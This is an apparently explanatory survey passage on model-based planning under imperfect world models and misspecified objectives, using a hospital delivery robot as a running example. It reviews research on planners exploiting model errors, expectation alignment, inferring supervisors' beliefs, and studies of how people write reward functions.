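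Their worst case has two states. In the real environment, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, it has a 0.5% chance per step of falling into a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. The model's error applies at every step and always lowers the predicted reward, and a fall loses all later reward.

Real errors are rarely like that, because many concern states that a sensible policy never visits, some make the value estimate too high and others too low, and most shift probability between next states of similar value. The hospital's two outcomes at the bridge differ by only 7 minutes, so an L1 error of 1, a hundred times the error above, makes the estimate wrong by ½ × 1 × 7 = 3.5 minutes.

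### How search favours overrated plans

The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, which may be high because the plan is good or because the model overrates it. Its regret is at most the amount by which the model underrates the best plan plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. Because this selection favors overrated plans, the rarity of the worst case is less reassuring than it would be if the planner chose at random.

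Suppose that every plan is really worth 50, and that the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate among 10 plans will be about 58 on average. With 100 plans it will be about 63, and with 10,000 about 69. The highest estimate rises because a larger search has more chances to find a large error, even though the model is equally accurate in each case. There is no regret here because all the plans are equally good, but regret appears once some of the overrated plans are bad.

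*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this arises in autonomous driving. A planner that keeps to manoeuvres well represented in its training data can rely on its model but can hardly improve on the driving in that data. To do better, it has to consider braking later or pulling out earlier than competent drivers do. Logs of competent driving contain few such manoeuvres and even fewer of the crashes that follow, so the model is least reliable for the manoeuvres that might improve the plan.

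Low error on past data therefore gives limited protection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model fits randomly collected data as closely as one likes, but the option it ranks best, at the far end of the line, has a large predicted benefit and a true benefit of zero. A second version of the simulation lemma, also in the 2022 survey, shows this more generally. It has one term for the model's average error on its data and another for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Eliminating the model's error on its data removes only the first term.

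*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that it is nearly impossible for a transition model to be wrong but never misleading. It defines two transition models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose that the policies being compared include some policy and all small variations on it, and that neither model ties all policies. Then the two models either rank all the policies identically or are exploitable. This remains true when only nearly optimal policies count.

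The theorem is only a limited cause for concern, because the reversal may be tiny and may not involve the policy the planner picks. The map that gives the bridge a 55% chance of being open is an example. A robot that takes the path nine times in ten and the corridor otherwise has an average cost of 6.3. That is lower than the bridge's true average of 6.5 and higher than the 6.15 in the map, so the map is exploitable, but the planner still takes the path.

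The same paper has a more useful result about reversals larger than a given tolerance, where each model rates its own best choice above the other model's by more than that amount. With rewards between 0 and 1, an L1 error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, no such reversal can occur at effective horizons $1/(1-\gamma)$ of up to about 15 steps. At 100 steps, the result rules out only reversals larger than 33.1, the same number as in Lobel and Parr's bound. A short planning horizon therefore partly protects against a bad model, but it also makes the planner ignore distant consequences that may be real.

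### Better predictions, worse plans

Engineers usually get a walking robot's transition model by training a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and then plan with it. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the network is trained to predict accurately, but more accurate predictions don't necessarily lead the planner to better decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a small network that predicts camera images. It may use its capacity on the background, which fills most of the picture, and miss the small moving objects that matter for control.

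Lambert and colleagues tested how closely prediction accuracy correlates with control performance. They collected 1,000 models of cartpole, where a cart must balance a pole, and 2,400 of half cheetah, a simulated running robot. They scored each model's one-step predictions on three sets of data by likelihood, the probability the model assigned to what happened. Then they planned with each model and averaged the reward over ten trials. If better prediction reliably meant better control, the correlations between likelihood and reward should be close to 1.

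| Data for scoring the predictions | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs from the agent's own learning | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Some of the shortfall may be noise, since there were only ten trials. The result of another experiment is harder to attribute to noise. Lambert and colleagues took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and altered only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. They searched for this model deliberately, so the result shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

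Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found 46 papers that proposed solutions to objective mismatch. Most of these solutions train the model to be useful for making decisions.

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) provides the cleanest recent evidence that planning success depends more on which variables a model mispredicts than on its total error. In the paper's grid world, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Only six of the twelve state variables matter for this task; the others include the position of a wandering distractor. Across 55 models, planning success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total prediction error and −0.84 with error on the six relevant variables. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% succeeded 97% and 37% of the time.

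This result is partly built in, because the planner's scoring ignored the irrelevant variables by design, and 48 of the 55 models were the true dynamics plus artificial noise. It is also hard to use, because Wang and colleagues tried and failed to estimate from a learned model which variables mattered. Which variables matter also depends on the task. A colour signal was irrelevant in the key-and-door task, but in another task it determined which of two goals was safe and which was a hazard, and the ranking of the models reversed. So no single accuracy score can establish that a model is adequate for every objective someone might later give the planner.

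For models that generate video, *World-in-World* (2025) similarly found that realistic pictures did not guarantee success at tasks. Controllability, roughly how well the predicted video follows the agent's actions, mattered more.

### Longer search, worse plans

The experiments above show that a model's errors can make a planner perform worse. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) documents planners exploiting such errors. The planners use latent world models, which predict a compressed description of a future camera image, and look for actions whose predicted result is closest to an image of the goal. They search with the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal image, centres the next samples on those, and repeats this 30 times.

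Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in the simulator after every round. In the Wall task, where an agent has to pass through a door into another room, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. Whenever they could compare a successful plan with the failing plan that replaced it, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

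This complements the drawer experiment by Bakshi and Bose, where the simulator was exact and the error was in the learned reward. Here the true cost is the planner's own objective, measured on the image the simulator actually produces. The objective stays fixed, so the gap between predicted and true cost comes from the model.

The cause on Wall was a mismatch in the training data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both and had a normal error on held-out data, but it underestimated by half how far an action changes the position. The search therefore found plans with oversized actions that worked only in the model's mistaken predictions. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the final plan succeeded 82% of the time.

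They also measured the share of problems solved in some round that the final plan failed to solve. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, this share was between 14% and 68%. In the other six it was at most 8%, and in two of those it was zero. The measure somewhat overstates the problem, because one lucky plan in 30 counts as a solution that the planner then lost. On Wall, the fall in the overall success rate rules out luck as the main explanation, but on another navigation task the rate fell only from 80% to 77%. Many of these systems therefore exploit model errors, but not all of them do. All the evidence comes from simulation.

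Limiting the planner to actions in the range of the training data reduced the share of lost solutions on Wall from 52% to 37%. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the share stayed at 16% because the plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. The predicted cost was almost useless for telling a failing plan from a working one, as expected after a search that lowers it in both. Methods that do better need another source of information.

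Replanning can hide the effect of an error in the transition model. With the published settings for Wall, which stop each search after 10 rounds and let the agent plan a second time from where it ended up, 88% of attempts succeeded. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that never checked the real outcome of its actions succeeded in 36% of episodes with a thirty-step look-ahead, and one that checked and replanned after every step succeeded in 52%. Feedback like this helps when the agent can recover from a bad first plan, but a car that has pulled out too early may not get the chance to replan.

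### When the model gets the blame

Some failures with a learned model come from the planner's search rather than the model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) counts a failure as a search error if another planner, with the same model, cost function and computing budget, would have avoided it. The standard planner for these models samples each action independently. Holding a decision for several steps instead, with the model unchanged, raised success in ten of thirteen settings, though not always significantly. *CriticJEPA* (2026) likewise improved control by changing only how the system generates and judges plans.

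The two kinds of fault are hard to separate. Some of the Wall failures would arguably count as search errors under this definition, since a search that stops after 11 rounds avoids them. But the longer search was better at minimising the predicted cost, which was its purpose.

Two papers from August 2026 show how easily a fault in the planner's objective can be mistaken for an error in the transition model. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model whose one-step prediction errors differed by up to a factor of seven. For nearby goals, the more accurate versions planned better. For distant goals, the two most accurate did worse than random actions. This looks like objective mismatch, or like small errors building up over a long horizon. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) studied the same system, which reached 94% of goals 25 steps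 away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. It found that the fault lay in the objective the planner was minimising, so closing the gap required no change to the model, and training it further would have been wasted effort.

### Learned models and forgotten side effects

A learned model can also make errors in the objective more likely, even when its predictions are right. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) argue this for symbolic planning in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*. They are concerned with side effects, meaning any change a plan causes in the real world that the goal did not explicitly ask for.

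When people build a planning problem by hand, they usually write the model and the goal together. Someone listing the effects of driving through a ward will probably think about who is in it. If the model is learned from data, the person who writes the goal may never have had to think about the patients. They may not know that the model contains a fact for "patient awake", or may misread what a fact means, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". The model may also lack the fact or wrongly rule out the effect. If learned models make planning available to untrained users, more users will expect the system to fill in the obvious, as a human assistant would.

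But a learned model may also represent far more facts than anyone would write by hand, and this can expose side effects that the goal leaves out. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a robot truck whose only goal is to reach a factory, and which leaks oil on the way, blocking the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. Because the model records which squares have oil, a planner can look for a plan that changes as few facts as possible, or one that leaves the animals able to reach their own goals. In the hospital, a planner with facts about each patient could find that the corridor route changes a dozen of those facts and the outside path changes none, even if nobody had written a disturbance cost.

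The argument is plausible, but Klassen and colleagues do not test whether people write worse goals for learned models, and they built the truck's model by hand with the oil facts included. Counting changed facts is also crude, since switching on a light counts as much as waking a patient. Protecting other agents' goals distinguishes between such changes better but requires a list of those goals.

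The benefit also depends on the model representing facts that someone can name. The latent models in Tian and colleagues' experiments describe a scene as a long list of unlabelled numbers, so nobody can look up whether a patient is awake. Even with named facts, the planner can avoid only the side effects that its model predicts. If the training data came from nights when the ward was empty, the model would predict that using the corridor disturbs nobody.

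## What if the supervisor is wrong about what the robot can do?

Suppose the hospital staff believe that the robot can't open the ward doors and has to choose between the outside path, which takes 6 minutes, and the footbridge, which takes 6.5 on average. They write a cost function that counts only minutes, which would send the robot along the path if they were right. But the robot can open the doors, so it takes the corridor in 4 minutes and disturbs the patients, for a regret of 3.

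The planner's model is correct here, and the staff care about the patients as much as ever. They left the disturbance out of the cost function because they saw no way it could happen. Asking them to check the cost function wouldn't help, because it gives the right answer for the robot they are imagining.

### Two models and a set of expectations

Mechergui and Sreedharan designed their 2024 framework, expectation alignment, for this kind of mistake. It describes the task with two domains. The robot's domain $\mathcal{D}^R$ contains everything in the MDP except the reward, and the human's domain $\mathcal{D}^H$ contains the supervisor's beliefs about those same components. The two domains have the same states and starting state but can differ in their actions, transition probabilities and discount factor.

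The supervisor's wishes are written as a set of expectations, each of the form $\langle S_e, \mathcal{O}, k\rangle$. $S_e$ is a group of states, $\mathcal{O}$ is a comparison such as "=" or ">", and $k$ is a number between 0 and 1 with which the robot's frequency of visits to the group is compared. "Never enter the ward" becomes $\langle \{\text{ward}\}, =, 0\rangle$, and "get to the clinic" becomes $\langle \{\text{clinic}\}, >, 0\rangle$. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume only that constraints of this form can express what people want, not that people keep them in their heads.

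A reward is human-sufficient if every policy the supervisor thinks the robot might choose under it meets all the expectations in the human's domain. It is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's domain breaks an expectation there. The minutes-only cost function is both human-sufficient and misspecified.

The test is pass or fail, so it can't express the staff's view that a disturbance is as bad as 5 extra minutes. The nearest expectation is a ban on entering the ward. The ban works in the building as it stands, but it would be wrong if the bridge were gone and the path took 12 minutes.

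### Is there a reward that works in both models?

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove in their first theorem that, for some pairs of domains, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified for the robot, so no reward is right in both. In their example, one switch leads to a safe end state and another leads to an unsafe one, but the supervisor believes the reverse.

Suppose the supervisor thinks switch A is the safe one, but it is actually B. If the reward depends only on which switch the robot presses, a human-sufficient reward must be higher for A than for B, so the robot presses A and ends up in the unsafe state. Any reward that makes the robot press B looks wrong to the supervisor.

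The proof depends on attaching rewards to actions, which rules out rewarding the end states because the robot can't act in them. Suppose the robot instead gets 1 for being in the safe state and 0 for being in the unsafe one. The supervisor expects it to press A, but it presses B and ends up where the supervisor wanted, so this reward works in both models. The paper's experiments do attach rewards to states.

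The same repair works for any task where the supervisor wants the robot to reach one state and avoid some others, as long as this is possible in both domains. The repaired reward function gives a bonus in the goal state, a large penalty in each forbidden state, and zero everywhere else. A policy that meets the expectations scores above zero, and if the penalty is large enough, no policy that enters a forbidden state can be optimal.

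For other expectations the theorem survives. Suppose a night robot has two settings, and the staff want it to end up in the east ward on 40% to 60% of nights and in the west ward on the rest. They believe that the first setting sends it east on 50% of nights and the second on 80%. To make the first setting look best to them, the reward has to favour the west ward. In fact the second setting sends the robot east on only 20% of nights, so a reward that favours the west ward makes the robot choose the second setting. Here no reward on the end states works in both models. (The theorem also holds, trivially, whenever the robot can't meet the expectations at all.)

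Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that methods like inverse reward design, which infers the intended reward from the written one, can't work in general because there may be no single reward to infer. That is true in general, but not for the reach-and-avoid tasks in their experiments, where a suitable reward exists but is hard to find. A penalty for disturbing patients would have been right in both domains, but the hospital staff had no reason to think of it.

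### From the written reward back to the expectations

Their algorithm assumes that the supervisor wants the robot to visit some states and never enter others, has written a human-sufficient reward, and expects the robot to follow an optimal policy. Under these assumptions, every optimal policy in the human's domain visits all the wanted states and enters none of the forbidden ones. The robot can't compute the sets of wanted and forbidden states, but it can compute larger sets that contain them.

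For the forbidden states, it takes the linear program for occupancy frequencies with the human's transition model $T^H$ and runs it once for each state $s_i$, with an extra term:

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a) + \alpha\sum_a x(s_i,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a) = V^*$$

and the usual bookkeeping constraints. $V^*$ is the value of the best policy in the human's domain, and $\alpha$ is any positive number. Because the constraint fixes the first sum, the program searches among the optimal policies for the one that visits $s_i$ most. If even that policy never visits $s_i$, the state goes on a list of possibly forbidden states.

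To find possibly wanted states, the robot keeps the same constraints and adds $\sum_a x(s_i,a)=0$. If the program has no solution, every optimal policy visits $s_i$, so the robot lists $s_i$ as possibly wanted.

In the staff's version of the hospital, the only optimal policy is to take the outside path. The ward and the bridge are therefore possibly forbidden, while the pharmacy, the path and the clinic are possibly wanted. The staff expected the robot to stay off the bridge only because they thought that route was slow, but this reason can't be inferred from the reward, so the lists are too long.

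The robot then switches to its own transition model $T^R$ and looks for a policy that satisfies both lists, using a slack variable $d_i \ge 0$ for each listed state:

$$\min \sum_i d_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x(s_i,a) = d_i \ \text{(possibly forbidden)}, \qquad \sum_a x(s_j,a) + d_j \ge \varepsilon \ \text{(possibly wanted)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive threshold. The published version has 0 instead, presumably by mistake. With 0, the constraint has no effect because neither term on the left can be negative. The threshold also matters because it determines what counts as a visit. A robot that reaches the clinic once in a thousand trips satisfies an expectation of "more than zero".

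If every slack variable is zero, the robot follows the policy it has found without asking anything, which in the hospital means taking the outside path. Otherwise it asks whether it needs to avoid, or visit, a state with positive slack. A yes makes the requirement firm, a no removes the state from the list, and the program runs again. The process ends when the robot finds a policy that needs no slack, can't meet the firm requirements, or has no states left to ask about.

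Suppose builders have closed the outside path and only the robot knows, so it must use either the ward or the bridge. The program ranks these equally because each involves one visit per trip to possibly forbidden states. If the robot asks about the ward first, the staff tell it to keep out. It then asks about the bridge and the path, learns that the staff don't mind whether it uses them, and crosses the bridge. That is the right result, but the robot's program doesn't account for travel time. The algorithm uses the written reward only as evidence about the expectations, so among policies that meet them, it doesn't favor faster ones.

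### Results on five kinds of grid

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five grid domains, each in four sizes with five random layouts per size. In every case the expectations were to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen states. A program that knew the right answers played the supervisor. These are the averages for the largest grids:

| Domain | What the supervisor gets wrong | Grid | Questions | Seconds | Expectations the rival broke |
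|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Doesn't know about a moving walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | Where the obstacles are | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | Which doors the robot can use | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | Where the different terrains are | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | Which paths are open | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

Fourteen questions is few for a grid of 121 squares, though a person might still find answering them tiresome. An older method based on questions about side effects solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

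The last column shows results for a simplified version of inverse reward design. The original method infers a probability distribution over possible intended rewards, which takes a lot of computation. The simplified version gave a high reward to every state that might be wanted and a negative reward to every state that might be forbidden, then planned with those rewards and couldn't ask questions. The new algorithm broke no expectations because its design guarantees this when the assumptions hold. The comparison therefore mostly shows the value of being allowed to ask, and provides little evidence about inverse reward design itself.

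The most demanding assumption is that the robot knows the human's domain. If the robot is wrong about this, it may fail without noticing. Suppose it assumes that the staff know it can open the ward doors. If the cost function counts only minutes, the corridor is then optimal in what the robot believes is their model. The robot therefore never adds the ward to its list of possibly forbidden states, and it drives through without asking.

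Even when the method works as intended, it can make the robot take a slower route than necessary. A supervisor who doesn't know about the moving walkway won't expect the robot to use it, so the algorithm treats the walkway as possibly forbidden and avoids it whenever another route satisfies both lists, even though the supervisor might have been happy for the robot to use it.

An appendix relaxes the assumption that the supervisor expects a perfectly optimal policy. The supervisor may instead have any sufficiently good policy in mind, so a state is possibly forbidden if at least one such policy avoids it and possibly wanted if at least one visits it. Both lists grow, and a state can be on both, which probably means more questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan did not test this version.

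### The robot that can't climb ladders

A supervisor's wrong belief about the robot causes the same problem with symbolic goals as with numerical rewards. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan return to the tea-making robot whose user suggested that it climb a ladder to reach the good leaves. The robot can't follow that plan, but it can still use it to learn what the user wants.

The robot simulates the plan in the user's model and lists the facts that hold at the end. In this case, the tea is made, the leaves are good, and the robot has used the ladder. If the plan would have given the user what they wanted, their true goal includes the stated goal, and anything else in it is also on the list. When the robot can make the whole list true in some other way, it does so without asking. Here it can't use the ladder, so it has to find out whether using the ladder is part of the user's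 goal.

Asking "Is tea all you want?" would not work, because the user would never think to mention that the tea should contain water. The robot asks about one fact at a time instead. To choose which, it estimates how likely each fact $f$ is to belong to the true goal $G^*$:

$$p(f\in G^*) \propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi^H)-C(\pi^*_f)|}$$

where $C(\pi^H)$ is the length of the user's plan, $C(\pi^*_f)$ is the length of the shortest plan in the user's model that achieves the stated goal together with $f$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the user picks short plans. Someone who wanted any tea at all would not have bothered with the ladder, whereas wanting good leaves explains the detour. Wanting the robot to use the ladder explains it equally well, which is why the robot needs to ask. It starts with the facts whose answers look most likely to settle whether it can do the task at all. Over ten runs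 of the tea problem it asked 4.2 questions on average, out of a possible 8.

Deciding whether the robot can reach the true goal within a given number of questions is PSPACE-hard. Roughly, this means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof takes an ordinary planning problem and gives the user a false belief in a magic action that achieves the goal at once. The robot still has to solve the original problem, which is already PSPACE-hard. The result shows that the false belief doesn't make the task easier, but it doesn't show how much harder the task becomes.

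Mechergui and Sreedharan took 25 problems from five planning-competition domains and deleted one fact from each goal. They made the user's model by deleting preconditions and negative effects at random, so the simulated users were always too optimistic about the robot. In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot could achieve everything the user expected and asked nothing. In the other 12, it asked about 28% to 95% of the facts it could have asked about, and more than 80% in eight of them. One problem, about a planetary rover, took 29 questions on average. Most of the reduction in questions therefore came from first checking whether any were needed. It is unclear whether carefully ordering the questions helped, because the experiments didn't include a robot that asked in random order.

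### Things the supervisor thinks are inevitable

People also leave out wishes they expect to come true anyway. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2025) describes a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know the city has a metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. Perhaps they were looking forward to that, but they didn't ask for it because they thought every route went that way.

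A bottleneck is a state that every route to the goal passes through. Tulli and colleagues assume that the user's unstated subgoals are among the bottlenecks in the user's model. The robot starts with a set of models the user might have, finds the bottlenecks in each, and treats all of them as possible subgoals, so it doesn't have to know the user's model exactly. A model's bottlenecks depend only on which moves are possible, not on their probabilities, so even an infinite set of models reduces to a finite number of cases.

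If the robot can pass through all the possible subgoals on its way to the goal, it does so without asking anything. Otherwise it has to ask, and it plans its questions by solving a second MDP. The states of this MDP record what the user has said so far, each action is a question, and each question carries a large penalty. Tulli and colleagues prove that the robot does no worse by asking first about the bottlenecks it can't reach. It has to ask about those eventually, and if the user needs even one of them, the task is impossible and the robot can stop asking.

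On 8 × 8 grids, the robot asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about everything. The exception was a grid with four rooms, where both asked 3.2. With only three trials per setting, some differences on smaller grids could be due to chance. Tulli and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on people.

Replacing one known model with a set of possible models makes the method more realistic, but the robot has more to ask about as the set grows. If it allowed for every belief a user could have, every state would be a bottleneck in some model, and the robot would have to consider the whole grid again. The experiments used between 5 and 20 models. The default is also odd for the tourist, who would walk through the centre even if they would happily have taken the metro.

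### Planning around the mistake

In the work so far, the supervisor gives an instruction and then only answers questions. If the supervisor can also intervene, a false belief can make them override a good plan. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies two agents who share a reward function but have different transition models. The AI agent has the correct model and commits to a policy. The person sees this policy and chooses the best response according to their own model.

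Suppose the footbridge is open 90% of the time, so crossing takes 3.7 minutes on average, but a nurse thinks it is open half the time and expects crossing to take 6.5 minutes. The outside path takes 6 minutes, and sending the robot there instead takes a quarter of a minute of her time. If the robot sets off for the bridge, she overrides it, because the total of 6.25 minutes is less than the 6.5 she expects. A robot that foresaw this would take the path from the start, saving her the quarter of a minute. If overriding took her a full minute, she would leave the robot alone, and the delivery would take 3.7 minutes on average.

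Simulations by Dimitrakakis and colleagues show the same pattern. In one, a person shares control of a car on a motorway and overestimates the risk of an accident in the faster lanes. An AI that accounted for this error did considerably better than one that assumed the person's model was correct. When the penalty for intervening was small, the second AI did worse than leaving the person in full control, because the person kept overriding it and incurring the penalty. When the penalty was large, most of the losses disappeared.

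They also bound how much the AI can lose by ignoring the disagreement. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two transition models differ by at most $\epsilon$ in L1 distance, the AI loses at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ compared with the best joint policy. The bound grows with the square of the horizon, as in the simulation lemma, and becomes uninformative just as quickly. At their discount factor of 0.95, no policy can earn more than 20, and the bound exceeds that once $\epsilon$ is above about 0.026. Finding the AI's best policy is NP-hard, so they use an approximate method that works backwards from the last step.

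The AI in this model cannot tell the nurse how often the bridge is open, so it can only work around her. It also has to know what she believes, and Dimitrakakis and colleagues leave estimating that to future work.

### Do beliefs really affect what people ask for?

All these methods assume that people's beliefs about the robot and its surroundings shape their instructions and feedback. Researchers had mostly taken this for granted until Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested it in a randomised trial with 211 participants. They helped an elf called Elfie plan routes to a cookie across a grid full of holes. Half read that the ground was stable, and half that it was slippery near the edges. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw Elfie move, so they couldn't check what they had read about the ground.

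Participants who read that the ground was slippery thought Elfie was more likely to slip, and their feedback favoured routes further from the holes. The effect did not differ detectably whether participants chose the better of two routes, corrected a route, or stopped Elfie to make her replan. A learning system that assumed all participants judged this risk correctly would mistakenly conclude that some of them preferred longer routes for their own sake.

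The instructions also affected feedback in ways that the participants' stated beliefs didn't explain. A single five-point question may have measured those beliefs badly, or some participants may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Nearly all the participants were students or others at one university, and the instructions were blunter than most real misunderstandings. Still, the trial is good evidence for the basic assumption. Shaheen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Dandekar and colleagues, closer to the hospital case, which found that people's preferences between behaviours depend on what they think the agent can do.

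### Finding out what the supervisor believes

One way to learn a person's beliefs is to watch them do a task whose reward is already known. Suppose a nurse steers the robot herself and only wants to be quick. If she takes the 6-minute outside path instead of the bridge, that shows only that she thinks the bridge is open less than 4/7 of the time. If on another errand she chooses the bridge over an 8-minute alternative, she must think it is open more than 2/7 of the time. Together, the two choices put her estimate between 29% and 57%.

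In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) turn this idea into an algorithm. They assume that people choose actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ according to the person's own transition model. The algorithm searches for the transition model that makes the observed actions most likely. With only one task, almost any behavior fits a model in which the person expects every action to lead straight to the target. Using several tasks with different targets rules out this explanation.

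In one test, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft with three thrusters. They crashed often, and their actions made more sense for a slower version of the game. The system then worked out where each action would have taken the craft in the slower game and chose the action that would bring the real craft closest to that result. With this help, players crashed less and landed successfully more often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

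Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that the system had learned the players' beliefs accurately. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the help also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. The learned model was also very simple, in that game speed mattered far more than its six other settings.

Expectation alignment needs the supervisor's beliefs to interpret the reward, while this method needs the reward to find the beliefs, so the two can be combined only if the supervisor first does some practice tasks with a known reward. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, try to learn the reward and the beliefs together from people's ratings of a robot's behaviour. They assume that people rate behaviour highly when it matches what they would have expected the robot to do, given their wishes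 and their beliefs about the robot.

In a simulated grid, the rater falsely believed that the robot's "up" and "down" actions were swapped. A method that allowed for false beliefs learned rewards at a distance of 12.2 from the true ones. Without that allowance, the same method was off by 26.7 and reversed the good and bad places.

Gong and Zhang also ran a study with 24 people. Half rated a wheeled robot fetching coffee in the rain, and half rated a humanoid one. An umbrella kept the robot dry but could make it spill the coffee. People thought the humanoid was more likely to spill, although the researchers had made it less likely to, and they cared more about the humanoid getting wet. The method correctly inferred which group cared more about the robot getting wet, while the version that ignored people's beliefs got the order wrong. This is encouraging, but with only two groups to order,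 guessing would have been right half the time.

No amount of such data can fully separate a supervisor's beliefs from her wishes. A nurse who never sends the robot over the bridge may think the bridge is usually closed, or she may dislike it. Gong and Zhang acknowledge this and rely on prior assumptions about which rewards and beliefs are plausible.

However, small errors about a person's beliefs may not matter much. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), simulated demonstrators underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, and a learner that didn't account for this tried to infer their rewards. The error in the inferred reward depended more on how much the demonstrators' false beliefs changed their behaviour than on how wrong those beliefs were.

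Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when a robot can learn what people want from their ratings even if they have false beliefs about its behaviour. They treat a person's rating as a weighted sum of the features the person believes the behaviour has. Suppose the hospital staff judge trips by minutes and disturbances. They rate a trip through the corridor at −4, believing that it took 4 minutes and disturbed nobody. From that rating alone, the robot learns that each minute lowers the rating by 1, but it learns nothing about disturbances. If the staff also give −10 to a trip that they believe took 5 minutes and caused one disturbance, the robot can work out that a disturbance lowers the rating by 5. It knows that the corridor trip also caused a disturbance, so it correctly scores that trip at −9 instead of −4.

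In general, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur can be produced by scaling and adding the combinations people believe they have seen. The robot still has to know what the staff believed about each trip. Lang and Forré show that an approximate account of people's beliefs can be enough if its features translate linearly into the ones people actually use. They suggest building such an account from the internal representations of large AI models, but haven't tested this.

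## How reliably do people write and check formal objectives?

It is hard to write a correct reward even for the robot one has in mind, though expectation alignment assumes that a supervisor can do this. When 30 people with training in reinforcement learning had an hour to write a reward for a small grid world, 16 failed, even though they knew what the agent could do and what it was supposed to achieve.

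### A hungry agent in a small grid

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment at four US research universities for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They call the participants experts, which is too strong a term for a group of 17 PhD students, 7 undergraduates, 5 master's students and one postdoctoral researcher.

The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its task is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry after any step in which it didn't eat, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go to the water and drink. Participants chose the reward per step for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They also chose the discount factor and the learning algorithm.

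Rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, in that order, describe the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from them. Yet 97% of the participants used other numbers to guide the agent, a practice known as reward shaping, for example by rewarding it for not being thirsty.

Booth and colleagues then used value iteration to find the best policy under each submitted reward and discount factor, and counted the steps on which the agent was not hungry. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. These failures don't depend on how well a learner trained, so a planner with the same objective would fail in the same way.

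One participant ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty as best, then only hungry, then only thirsty, then both, and gave these states rewards of 1, 0.3, −0.35 and −1 respectively. This ranking of individual moments is sensible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever.

By a rough calculation that ignores the discount factor, an agent can earn less by leaving the water to eat than by staying there. In the study's smaller grid, the walk between food and water can take 9 steps. A complete trip earns at most 9 × 0.3 on the way to the food, about 10 × 1 while the agent eats, and 9 × (−1) on the thirsty walk back. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 per step when it isn't thirsty, which averages 0.17 if it is thirsty one step in ten. Thirst also cuts some trips short, which makes leaving the water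 even less rewarding.

Most participants (83%) set rewards by ranking how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, so a modest reward the agent can collect at every step may outweigh a large one that takes many steps to reach. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the failures. In terms of occupancy frequencies, people assigned rewards to states without considering how often the agent could visit them.

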